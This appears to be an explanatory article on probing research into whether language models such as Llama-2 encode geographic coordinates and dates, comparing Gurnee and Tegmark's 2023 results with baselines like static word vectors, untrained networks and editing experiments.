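# Baselines for claims that language models encode coordinates and dates

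## Probes, R² and what a baseline removes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers and transforms that list repeatedly. Nobody can tell what the numbers record by looking at them, so researchers train small predictors, called probes, to find out which facts they can recover. The best-known case for place and time is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (October 2023), which used only weighted sums of the numbers inside Llama-2 models to recover the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models hold something like a map and a timeline. But a weighted sum can also recover a good deal from inputs that need much less training or none, such as word vectors from the 2010s or a network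 whose weights are still random. How to interpret the 2023 result therefore depends on how well probes do with those inputs on the same names.

### From a name to a vector

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model then looks up a trained vector for each token. This vector is the input embedding, or layer 0, and is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the three Llama-2 models in the study. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each position, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called an activation. It has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B.

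Barenholtz (2026) reran part of the 2023 study with simpler inputs in the preprint *World Properties without World Models* and found that 97% of the names take more than one token under the tokenizer of Pythia, an open family of research models. The median is three. A token's activation in these models can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the last token of a name is the only position within the name where all of it is available. Gurnee and Tegmark took their measurements there. At layer 0, the activation at that position is usually just the embedding of a final word or fragment.

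### The probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes a probe as a second, separate predictor that maps a model's intermediate representations to some property of the input. The model itself stays frozen. In the 2023 study the procedure went as follows. Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the model, in some runs behind a short prompt, and saved the last-token activation at every layer. For n names this gives a matrix A with n rows and one column for each number in the activation. A second matrix Y holds the true values: latitude and longitude for a place, a date for a person or event. Ridge regression then finds the weights W that turn the one into the other:

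Ŵ = argmin ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. With thousands of weights per coordinate, a regression without the penalty could easily fit chance patterns in the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the probe on each training name after fitting it to all the others. They then applied the probe to held-out names. They fitted a separate probe for each layer, and their main scores come from the layer 60% of the way through the model.

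Researchers deliberately restrict the probe to a linear one because a more powerful predictor might compute the property itself, or memorize it, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the model. Belinkov cites experiments by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and found that nonlinear probes tended to learn even those, while linear probes mostly did not. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a small nonlinear probe, and its R² was never more than 0.02 above the linear probe's.

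### What R² measures

The score throughout is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value for item i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean of the true values. For four people who died in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1800, the mean is 1650 and the squared distances from it add up to 50,000. If a probe predicts 1550, 1600, 1650 and 1750, three of its predictions are off by 50 years, the squared errors add up to 7,500, and R² is 1 − 7,500/50,000 = 0.85. A predictor that always predicts 1650 scores 0. One that reverses the order, predicting 1800, 1700, 1600 and 1500, scores −3, so R² can be negative.

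The denominator matters a lot for what follows. If the four people had died in 500, 1000, 1500 and 2000 instead, the very same errors of 50 years would give an R² of 0.994. Nothing about the probe has improved; the targets are just further apart. The same thing happens with places. Somebody who guesses the middle of New York City for every address in it is never off by more than a few dozen kilometres and scores about 0, while a probe on the whole world can be off by hundreds of kilometres and score close to 1. An R² on one dataset is not comparable with an R² on another, and a high value on widely spread targets is compatible with rather coarse predictions. (For places, the reported score is the average of the R² for latitude and the R² for longitude.)

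### The six datasets and the headline scores

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dated people, works and events. These are the linear-probe scores on held-out names, for the smallest and the largest Llama-2 model:

| Dataset | Names | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
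| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and range from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea. To exclude places that might be missing from a model's training data, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years. This source overrepresents the English-speaking world, and they note that the sample contains far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. The US set adds counties, zip codes, cities and colleges. The New York set is a city government list of places such as schools, churches, bridges and housing projects.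 Gurnee and Tegmark attribute its low scores to the obscurity of most of these places. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, with at most the 350 most famous included from each decade. The works date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines ran in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

The wording of the names and the way they are split between training and test sets both affect the baselines. About a quarter of the world places originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe on the last token would have been a probe on the word "Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The state's name is no longer last, but any representation that draws on the whole name can still contain information from it. Songs and books also carry their creator's name ("Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody"), since many titles are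 too generic to identify a work. To prevent a probe from scoring well on test names because it was trained on related ones, Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works on the same side of the split. They did the same with New York locations that belong to one complex, such as a university or an airport.

The scores themselves look reliable. Barenholtz used only two of the six datasets, world places and historical figures. He extracted Llama-2-7B's activations for them again and got scores of 0.87 and 0.78, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 in the original.

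The scores are also old. Gurnee and Tegmark presented the paper at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, but both the work and Llama-2 date from 2023. The Pythia models they tested scored much lower, and they suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens of text and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. If the amount of training text matters that much, the table is a poor guide to the much larger models of 2026. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) still uses Llama-2-7B and two of these datasets, fitting a new kind of probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) study commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and others, which return one vector for a whole text and don't expose their internals. Instead of fitting a probe, they subtract the vectors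 of late texts from those of early ones, add up the differences to get a time axis, and rank other texts by their similarity to that axis. The rankings follow chronology and geography to a meaningful degree, but they don't provide an R² to compare with the 2023 scores.

### What to compare 0.88 with

A probing score can't be judged high or low without a baseline. Belinkov illustrates this with a hypothetical score of 87.8, and the same is true of the R² of 0.88 for Llama-2-7B on world places. R² has a built-in comparison, since always guessing the mean scores 0, but this is a very weak baseline because it uses no information about the individual name, not even its spelling.

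A stronger baseline can predict coordinates without any prior knowledge of the world. It sees only how often each token appears in a name, and is fitted to a training set that contains dozens of Iowa counties with their coordinates. It will learn that places with "Iowa" in their names lie near 42° north and 93° west, so it will place a held-out county such as *Iowa's Dallas County* quite well. All of its geographic information comes from the training labels. A probe on a language model's activations can exploit the same regularity, and its R² would not reveal this.

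A baseline is a simpler representation of the same items, tested with the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names. The margin is the full model's score minus the baseline's score on those items. Anything the full model has that the baseline lacks could explain the margin, but it isn't needed to reach the baseline's score.

Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 paper compares large models with small ones and clean names with names preceded by ten random tokens, and it tests probes on countries and decades absent from the training names. It does not compare the models with a simpler representation of the same names. Earlier researchers had recovered city coordinates from static word vectors, which give each word a single fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. Gurnee and Tegmark set that work aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and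 found fairly weak correlations. That is a fair description of the older studies, but it doesn't show how well such vectors would do on 39,585 places. As Barenholtz points out, Gurnee and Tegmark did not run static vectors on their own data, and they began probing at layer 1, so their results do not show how much of this information the input embeddings already contained. Sebastian Ruder had made a similar complaint in a newsletter post on the paper, *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, where he found the maps unsurprising given earlier work and wanted that work used as a source of baselines.

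Another baseline is to run the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this and tests it with the world-places probe on a small Pythia model. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The randomization can be total or partial, and as the paper notes, "different nulls answer different questions". If every weight is random, nothing learned from text remains. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which is about another tool for finding readable features in activations, also uses a version that re-randomizes the layers but keeps the trained embeddings. A probe on that version still has access to everything the model learned about single tokens. Random features can also contain learned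 information. *No Training Required* (2019) obtained sentence representations from random encoders but fed them pretrained word vectors, so only the way of combining the words was random.

Hewitt and Liang's random labels, a widely used control of a different kind, add little here. They catch a probe that memorizes words that recur in the test set. In these datasets the test names are new to the probe, so no representation could predict their coordinates once those are shuffled.

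A model's margin over a static-vector baseline is meaningful only if both scores come from the same names. Not every word or entity has a static vector, and those with one tend to be better known and so easier for every method. Part of the margin could also come from vector size alone, because a probe's R² tends to rise with the number of inputs, and static vectors usually have 300 dimensions while Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096. Barenholtz checks this by also compressing the model's activations to their 300 most important dimensions.

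The baselines below differ in how much of the full model they keep. Only the entity vector also adds information, because someone has already matched the name to the right Wikipedia article, whereas the language model has to work out from the name alone which Dallas County is meant.

| Baseline | What the probe receives | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | last-token activation from a network with random weights | token identity and order, in scrambled form | all training on text |
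| Random layers, trained embeddings | last-token activation after random layers | what training stored for each token | trained attention and feed-forward layers |
| Random features | fixed random vectors for the tokens, or a random mixture of them | token identity | all training on text |
| Bag-of-tokens predictor | a count of each token in the name | token identity | training on text, context and word order |
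| Input embedding of the last token (layer 0) | the model's trained vector for the final token | learned associations of that one token | the rest of the name, and context |
| Mean of the input embeddings | the average of the model's trained vectors for all tokens in the name | learned associations of every token | context and word order |
| Static word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec, fastText) | the average of one fixed vector per word | word associations from a separate body of text | context and word order |
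| Static entity vector (Wikipedia2Vec) | one fixed vector for the identified person or place | entity identity and the associations of that entity | any processing of the name in context |

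## The case that trained models build maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark ran none of these baselines, but their case does not rest on the R² scores alone. They compare two hypotheses. The first is that a language model learns a massive collection of correlations but no coherent model of the process that produced its training text. The second is that compressing so much text leads it to learn compact, interpretable models of that process, which they call world models. They favor the second, but they describe their finding only as the "basic ingredients" of a world model, because a static layout of places and dates does not model how the world changes. They conjecture, but do not show, that a fuller causal model builds on these ingredients.

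### Depth, size and linear form

Across the three Llama-2 and six Pythia models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed, R² rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The rise looks like the network retrieving a fact about the place, since the layers would have little to add if the words of the name already revealed the location. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the components responsible to be mostly the same ones that earlier research linked to factual recall. That research found that early and middle feed-forward layers add information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name.

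Larger models also score higher. Llama-2-13B scores between the 7B and 70B models on all six datasets, and the relative gain from 7B to 70B is largest for New York City. The names are the same for every model, so the difference has to come from the models. Part of it could come from the larger models' longer activation vectors, which give the probe more inputs. But vector length can't explain why Llama-2-7B does so much better than Pythia-6.9B, whose vectors are equally long.

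The success of linear probes also supports the claim, because attention and feed-forward layers both start by taking weighted sums of the activation, so anything a linear probe can recover is also easily available to the rest of the network. Earlier evidence for such linear features mostly concerned yes-or-no properties, not continuous ones like latitude. On Llama-2-7B, Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe, which had 256 hidden units, did worse than their linear probe on four of the six datasets. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. However, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt and measured errors as distances on the globe, so the two results are not directly comparable.

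Asking Llama-2-70B for the latitude and longitude of a place before giving its name barely changed the scores. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that, because anything could follow a name, training favours activations that are useful for any later question about the place. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they expected, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

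### Transfer and rank order

A latitude probe that does well on a mixed list might be adding up unrelated directions, one for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without one type of entity and then tested it on that type. They measured proximity error, which for a lake is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the lake's true position than the lake's own predicted position is. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

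For Llama-2-70B on world places, the error was 0.113 when the probe had seen that type of entity in training and 0.147 when it had not. For historical figures it was 0.149 in both cases. The error rose more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271, and for headlines, from 0.144 to 0.219. Gurnee and Tegmark name the songs, films and books as the main exception, but note that the probe still predicted their order well. These works are not spread evenly over the decades, so a probe trained on two of the types can order the third correctly but date it too early or too late overall. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries and decades out of training, the errors on them rose but stayed better than chance.

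As a further check against memorization, Gurnee and Tegmark compressed the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and fitted probes to only the first few. Finding these directions doesn't require any coordinates. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R² did. They interpret this to mean that place and date are prominent enough to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its remaining weights to convert the model's own coordinate system into degrees and years. This is reasonable, but a representation that only separated the continents would already put many places in roughly the right order.

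### Why they set word vectors aside

Researchers could run all of these tests on static word vectors as well. Gurnee and Tegmark fault only the older studies, published between 2009 and 2017, for using a few hundred cities and finding weak correlations. They fault a 2021 study by Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard for using small models. That study probed both word vectors and language models for the coordinates of cities, and concluded that the models had learned only "limited" geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark think this is likely because the largest model had 345 million parameters, which they say is 500 times smaller than Llama-2-70B (the actual figure is about 200). Barenholtz conflates the two complaints, writing that Gurnee and Tegmark also fault the 2021 study for its few hundred cities.

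Model size may well explain why the language models of 2021 did poorly. It is no argument against the word vectors tested alongside them.

More recent decoding work can have the same gap. Feuerstein and colleagues built a time axis by subtracting embeddings of early texts from embeddings of late ones, then used it to rank State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. They measured agreement with the true order by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a random order. A Voyage AI embedding model reached 0.79. On a ranking of well-known places by longitude, a Google model reached 0.795. In a control on several years of news articles, they built the axis from randomly chosen texts. Correlations were much higher when these texts were correctly labelled early or late than when the labels were arbitrary.

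This control shows that not just any axis would put the articles in order. Both axes use the same embeddings, so it can't test the representation. With correctly labelled seeds, averaged word vectors might rank the articles similarly, and the control would look the same. Feuerstein and colleagues list drifting topics and jargon as possible explanations. An axis built from one period also failed to extend reliably to earlier or later dates, which they attribute to the axis reflecting changing content rather than universal time.

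### From reading to editing

A probe can recover information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this about their own probes, so they also examined single neurons, which are units of a feed-forward layer, each with one set of input weights and one set of output weights. They searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a trained probe, and found some that track location or date across all the types of entity in the datasets. Because a probe is trained on the true coordinates, they treat its score as a rough upper bound on how well the model represents them. A single neuron gives a lower bound, because its weights were trained only on next-word prediction. They call such neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned these features and uses them. However, finding these neurons among the many thousands in the network still depended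 on the true coordinates, because the search used a trained probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark then changed neurons directly. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token and repeated this over a range of values. This alone changed the predicted decade for the song, film and book they show. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from that layer.

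They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of the ten worst cases were climate classifications. For the other, they were mostly phrases like "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word should have been "Europe". For the layer-19 time neuron, only two of the ten were digits of a year, and most of the rest were titles of songs and albums. That could mean the neuron's date information helps the model recall a title, or that the neuron has as much to do with popular music as with time.

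Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited whole directions instead of single neurons. They asked Llama-2-13B for six kinds of number, including birth years, death years, latitudes and longitudes, for 1,000 well-known entities each. They then used partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the few directions that best predict a target, to predict the model's answers from its activations, whether or not those answers were correct. Seven directions predicted the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91. When they shuffled the answers or replaced the activations with random vectors, the method found nothing predictive. These controls rule out a chance fit, but random vectors are a far weaker baseline than word vectors because they don't identify the words in a name.

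Heinzerling and Inui next moved the activations along each direction in small steps and asked the question again. Without edits, the model correctly gives 1902 as Karl Popper's year of birth. Along one of the birth-year directions, the answer moves from 1880 to 2012, and the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the stated year is 0.98. The correlation is only 0.39 along another direction, and along a third the answer jumps to 1619 and back to 1888 on its way down. The same method changes the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a town in Saxony, from 12,000 through 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The order is right, but the last two figures look like the populations of China and the world, so the edit may be moving the model between familiar figures more than along a smooth scale.

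Chen and colleagues tested whether editing a city's location in the model's activations affects what the model says about its country. They used the probe's gradient to change the city's activation in small steps, moving the probe's prediction closer to the true coordinates. A separate classifier, trained to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then became more accurate. Edits in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not enough to change the answer.

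Chen and colleagues also had GPT-Neo complete the sentence "is located in the country of" by itself. Edits towards the true coordinates raised its accuracy by only 0.0018, and they suspect that the model was already close to its best. Edits away from the true coordinates reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This drop is hard to interpret, because pushing an activation far enough in a harmful direction could also destroy other information, and they describe the random-noise control only for the classifier. They did not compare GPT-Neo's activations with static vectors or an untrained network.

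The most detailed editing experiment on dates is in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. The new method also learns which functions of the year a linear probe can predict best, by minimizing

Σ ( f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b )²

over both the function f and the probe's weights w and intercept b. Here zᵢ is the year and xᵢ the activation, and f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise a constant would fit perfectly. (The method also penalizes large weights and wiggly functions.) It then fits further functions, each uncorrelated with those before it. A second regression finds the direction in the activations that goes with each function, and together the directions trace out a curve with one point for each year. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, those for time roughly pick out single decades,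 and many of those for places in the United States pick out single states. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed at something like this. They suggested that models locate a place or date relative to a mesh of reference points, with coarser and finer levels.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the experiment adds the vector for a target year to the activation at a title's last token, then measures the probability that the model gives a release year within two years of the target. It does this for 1,400 works and 70 target years at each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. Steering has some success, especially around layers 8 and 14, but its effect drops sharply after layer 15 and is gone by about layer 20. Probes still recover the dates from those later layers about as well as from the middle ones, so information can stay readable at a position many layers after changing it there stops affecting the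 output. The paper compares the steered runs only with unedited ones, and steers dates but not places.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, study space in another sense, the arrangement of objects in sentences such as "The cup is above the table." In Llama-3.2-3B they found directions for six relations that roughly add up, so that "above" plus "right" lies close to "above and right" once they reduce the activations to a few dimensions. They then added one of the directions to the activation and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 cases, including all 100 each for "above", "below" and "left", but only 62 of 100 for "in front" and 5 of 100 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it takes several tokens, but that doesn't explain the result for "behind".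 They report no simpler baseline, which matters here because the sentence contains the word "above", so even a word count could recover the relation. Adding a direction may also just make the model more likely to say the corresponding word.

### What a baseline can challenge

Researchers can use a baseline to challenge any argument that depends only on reading information out.

| Argument | What would weaken it |
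|---|---|
| High R² on held-out names | A simpler representation scores about as high |
| R² rises through the layers | The input embeddings already score nearly as high, or R² also rises in an untrained network |
| R² rises with model size | The input embeddings improve with size by as much |
| Nonlinear probes add little | The same is true of word vectors |
| Probes transfer across entity types | Probes on word vectors transfer equally well |
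| A few components give good rank order | A few components of word vectors do too |
| Single neurons track place or date | Single directions in word vectors track them equally well |

Barenholtz limits his claims to the probe results on this list and leaves out the findings on prompts, transfer across entity types and neurons. His comparisons don't include a transfer test on word vectors, though one would be easy to run on the released data.

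No score from another representation can refute the editing results. Word vectors, for example, don't produce answers that an edit could change, and Barenholtz puts causal and behavioural findings outside the scope of his baseline. The editing experiments need their own controls, such as edits of equal size in random directions and checks on whether unrelated answers also change. Even a well-controlled edit only shows that the model's output depends on a direction. The model could still have learned that direction from word associations, which are also useful for predicting the next word.

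## The case that word associations are enough

If a linear probe can recover latitude from static word vectors, recovering latitude from a language model doesn't show that the model has anything more than word associations. Barenholtz makes this argument explicitly, but the evidence for it goes back to at least 2009, when researchers were already extracting rough maps from word statistics.

### The argument and what it leaves open

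The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Static word vectors involve no computation over context.
2. Linear probes recover much of the same information about places and dates from static word vectors as from language models.
3. Therefore, success at decoding coordinates or dates cannot by itself separate a map or timeline from word associations.

The first premise is true because of how the word vectors are built. GloVe fits its vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, and Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that one version of Word2Vec implicitly does something very similar. The only later processing is averaging the vectors when a name has several words.

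The second premise is empirical, and whether it holds depends on what counts as "much". On the world places from the 2023 study, static word vectors reach an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. In the first version of his preprint, from March 2026, Barenholtz suggested, but did not test, three possible reasons for such a gap that don't require a different kind of representation. A language model can use context to tell Paris in France from Paris Hilton, it has seen far more text, and its vectors have more dimensions.

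A probe would score well on a model with a detailed internal map, but it might also score well on a model that has only a rich set of associations. We therefore can't use the score to determine which kind of model we have. The argument doesn't imply that language models lack maps, as Barenholtz himself says.

Soon after the 2023 paper appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, argued that correlating the positions of cities with what people write about them "is no substitute for a map". He had little doubt about the results, but he pointed out that Gurnee and Tegmark's figure places dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Marcus's co-author Ernie Davis suggested asking the model for the distance between one of those cities and a correctly placed one. Davis would bet at very long odds that the answer wouldn't reflect the wrong position, which he reasoned would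 mean the model isn't using the supposed map.

The probe's placement of American cities in the Atlantic is weaker evidence than it looks. When a regression has incomplete information about a place, it pulls the prediction towards the average of the training places, which moves an American city east into the ocean. The error may therefore come from the probe, and if so, there is no reason to expect it in the model's answers. Davis's more general question of whether the model uses positions at all is a good one, and probe scores can't answer it.

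### Maps from word statistics before 2023

The earliest of these studies, *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009), mapped 50 large US cities without a probe, using samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. Louwerse and Zwaan made word vectors by latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the table of counts, here to 300 dimensions. They then measured the similarity of every pair of city names and used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane, placing those with similar vectors close together. The correlation between this layout and the real map was 0.529 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.427 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.277 for the *New York Times*.

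Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, which could make cities in the same state look similar for a trivial reason. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a web corpus of a trillion words, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32. Twenty-eight students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a sheet with only a pair of axes, scored 0.562.

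These correlations are weak, and Recchia (2014) took them to suggest that someone relying on language statistics alone would have a fairly unreliable map. But Louwerse and Zwaan used the true coordinates only to check the finished layout, whereas a probe is fitted to them by regression. Without coordinates, their method also could not tell north from south or east from west, as Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*.

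Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained a predictor and tested it on unseen places. They used 1,000-dimensional Word2Vec vectors to predict hundreds of facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities, several times the few hundred cities that Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the older studies. They scored each numeric prediction by how far it would move a country up or down the ranking of all countries. The predictor did best on latitude and longitude, where its typical error was 7% of the length of the ranking, compared with 30% for always guessing the mean.

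They also predicted international calling codes quite well, with an error of 12% compared with 27% for the mean. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, those beginning with 3 belong to southern and eastern Europe, and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe, so a predictor that can distinguish the regions gets the codes roughly right. The predictor did worse than the mean on ISO numeric country codes, which are in roughly alphabetical order.

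In 2017, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues used geography to test word vectors in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, which Barenholtz cites as a precedent. None of this work compared word vectors with modern language models.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, made that comparison on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each city's name into three short sentences, such as "He lives in [city]", and averaged the activations for the name over the last four layers of each model. The models were two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which predict missing words from the text on both sides, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word. The static vectors were 300-dimensional Word2Vec embeddings trained on news. They fitted a Lasso regression, which is a linear probe with a different penalty from ridge, and a small nonlinear probe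 to each model's activations and to the static vectors, training on 80% of the cities and testing on the rest.

As a control, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities, fitted the probe again and measured its error, and they averaged this over ten repetitions. Their score is the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (error of the probe) / (error of the control)

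Both errors are average distances in kilometres. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than with shuffled coordinates, and 1 means it makes no errors.

| Representation | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.498 | 0.666 |
| BERT | 0.454 | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 0.555 | 0.585 |
| RoBERTa | 0.398 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.466 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.364 | 0.424 |

Word2Vec beat every language model except BERT-large with the linear probe, and all of them with the nonlinear probe. Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is accurate enough to identify the continent but not much more. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models do not encode much more geographic information than Word2Vec. They took the better results of the large versions over the small ones as a sign that text statistics contain geographic information that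 bigger models can pick up.

These scores are not on the same scale as R². If a probe halves every error relative to guessing the mean, its error reduction is 0.5 but its R² is about 0.75, because the squared errors fall to a quarter. The comparison was also uneven. The Word2Vec vectors were trained on around 150 billion words of news and BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and Liétard and colleagues did not look for the layer where each language model did best. In the recent comparisons, the language model had more training text, with 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 6 billion words for GloVe. So none of these comparisons isolates what processing a name in context contributes.

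### Why a word vector carries position

Why should a linear probe find latitude in a table of word counts at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical answer. They start from a table with one row and one column for each word, whose entries are approximately

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log ( Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ )

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs overall. The entry is 0 when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive when they do so more often. To a good approximation, training Word2Vec-style word vectors amounts to finding the largest components of this table. Each component assigns one number to every word, and a word's vector lists its numbers on the largest components, each scaled by that component's size.

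Karkada and colleagues then assume that for a set of places, or of dates, how often two names occur together depends only on the distance between them:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

The function C falls as the distance grows.

A small example shows what follows from this. Five towns, A to E, lie along a road at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a town's entry in the table is 1 with itself, 1/2 with a neighbour, 1/4 with a town two places away, and then 1/8 and 1/16. The table contains no positions, only the strength of association for each pair. After subtracting the average vector, the largest component gives the five towns these values:

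−0.56, −0.44, 0, 0.44, 0.56

The towns are already in the right order. A linear probe only has to rescale the values, and its best predictions are −1.73, −1.35, 0, 1.35 and 1.73, with an R² of 0.96. Another, smaller component has the values −0.44, 0.56, 0, −0.56 and 0.44, which go up and down more quickly along the road. If the probe can use both components, its predictions are exact. Reversing all the signs of a component changes nothing, so the table doesn't show which end of the road is west. The probe gets the direction from its training labels, information that Louwerse and Zwaan's method did without.

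Karkada and colleagues prove the general version for evenly spaced points. The components are waves along the line or across the map, and the slow waves are the largest. If association falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years in Wikipedia, the size of the nth component is

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) )

where σ is how far associations reach and kₙ is the frequency of the wave. A probe can combine a few slow waves into a rough coordinate, and each faster wave adds detail. Their bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is 1 for dates and 2 for places. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

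As one check against memorization, Gurnee and Tegmark used only a few principal components and still got good rank order. If word associations are enough, the same should be possible with word vectors.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on the 48 contiguous US states, computing the components it predicts from only the distances between the states' centres. They compared these with components from word vectors trained on Wikipedia, from a text embedding model and from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. All of them showed similar slow waves across the country. They made the comparison visually and chose the theory's two free parameters by eye. For Gemma, they also left out the largest component because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

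Real text doesn't follow the assumption exactly. The years of the two world wars distort the timeline because so many articles discuss them. Borders and capitals probably have similar effects in geography, since people mention a capital together with towns all over its country. The theory can still hold despite fairly large deviations. When Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, the word vectors still arranged the months in a circle, because words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons and link the months indirectly. They argue that the same holds for geography, though they ran this experiment only on months. But Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, controlled co-occurrence experimentally and found a condition in which standard word-vector methods could not reproduce maps.

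The proofs also apply only to word vectors. Language models seem to show the same shapes, but they can adjust to context. The word vector for "May" combines the month and the verb, while Gemma can use the sentence to distinguish them.

### Which words carry it

In the first version of his paper, Barenholtz looked for ordinary words that vary with location. He compared the GloVe vectors of 86 cities with those of more than 17,000 common English words, leaving out proper names. For each word, he correlated its similarity to the cities with their average temperature. Words associated with warm cities included "dengue" (0.62), "coconut" (0.61) and "crocodile" (0.54). Words associated with cold cities included "chemist" (−0.67), "physicist" (−0.59) and "violinist" (−0.59), along with words for winter sports. For historical figures, "ancient" and "mythology" were associated with early birth years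 and "industrial" with later ones.

Similarity to two words can predict a city's latitude or a person's year of birth surprisingly well. A city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" correlated at 0.61 with latitude and −0.79 with temperature. A person's similarity to "modern" minus their similarity to "ancient" correlated at 0.63 with year of birth.

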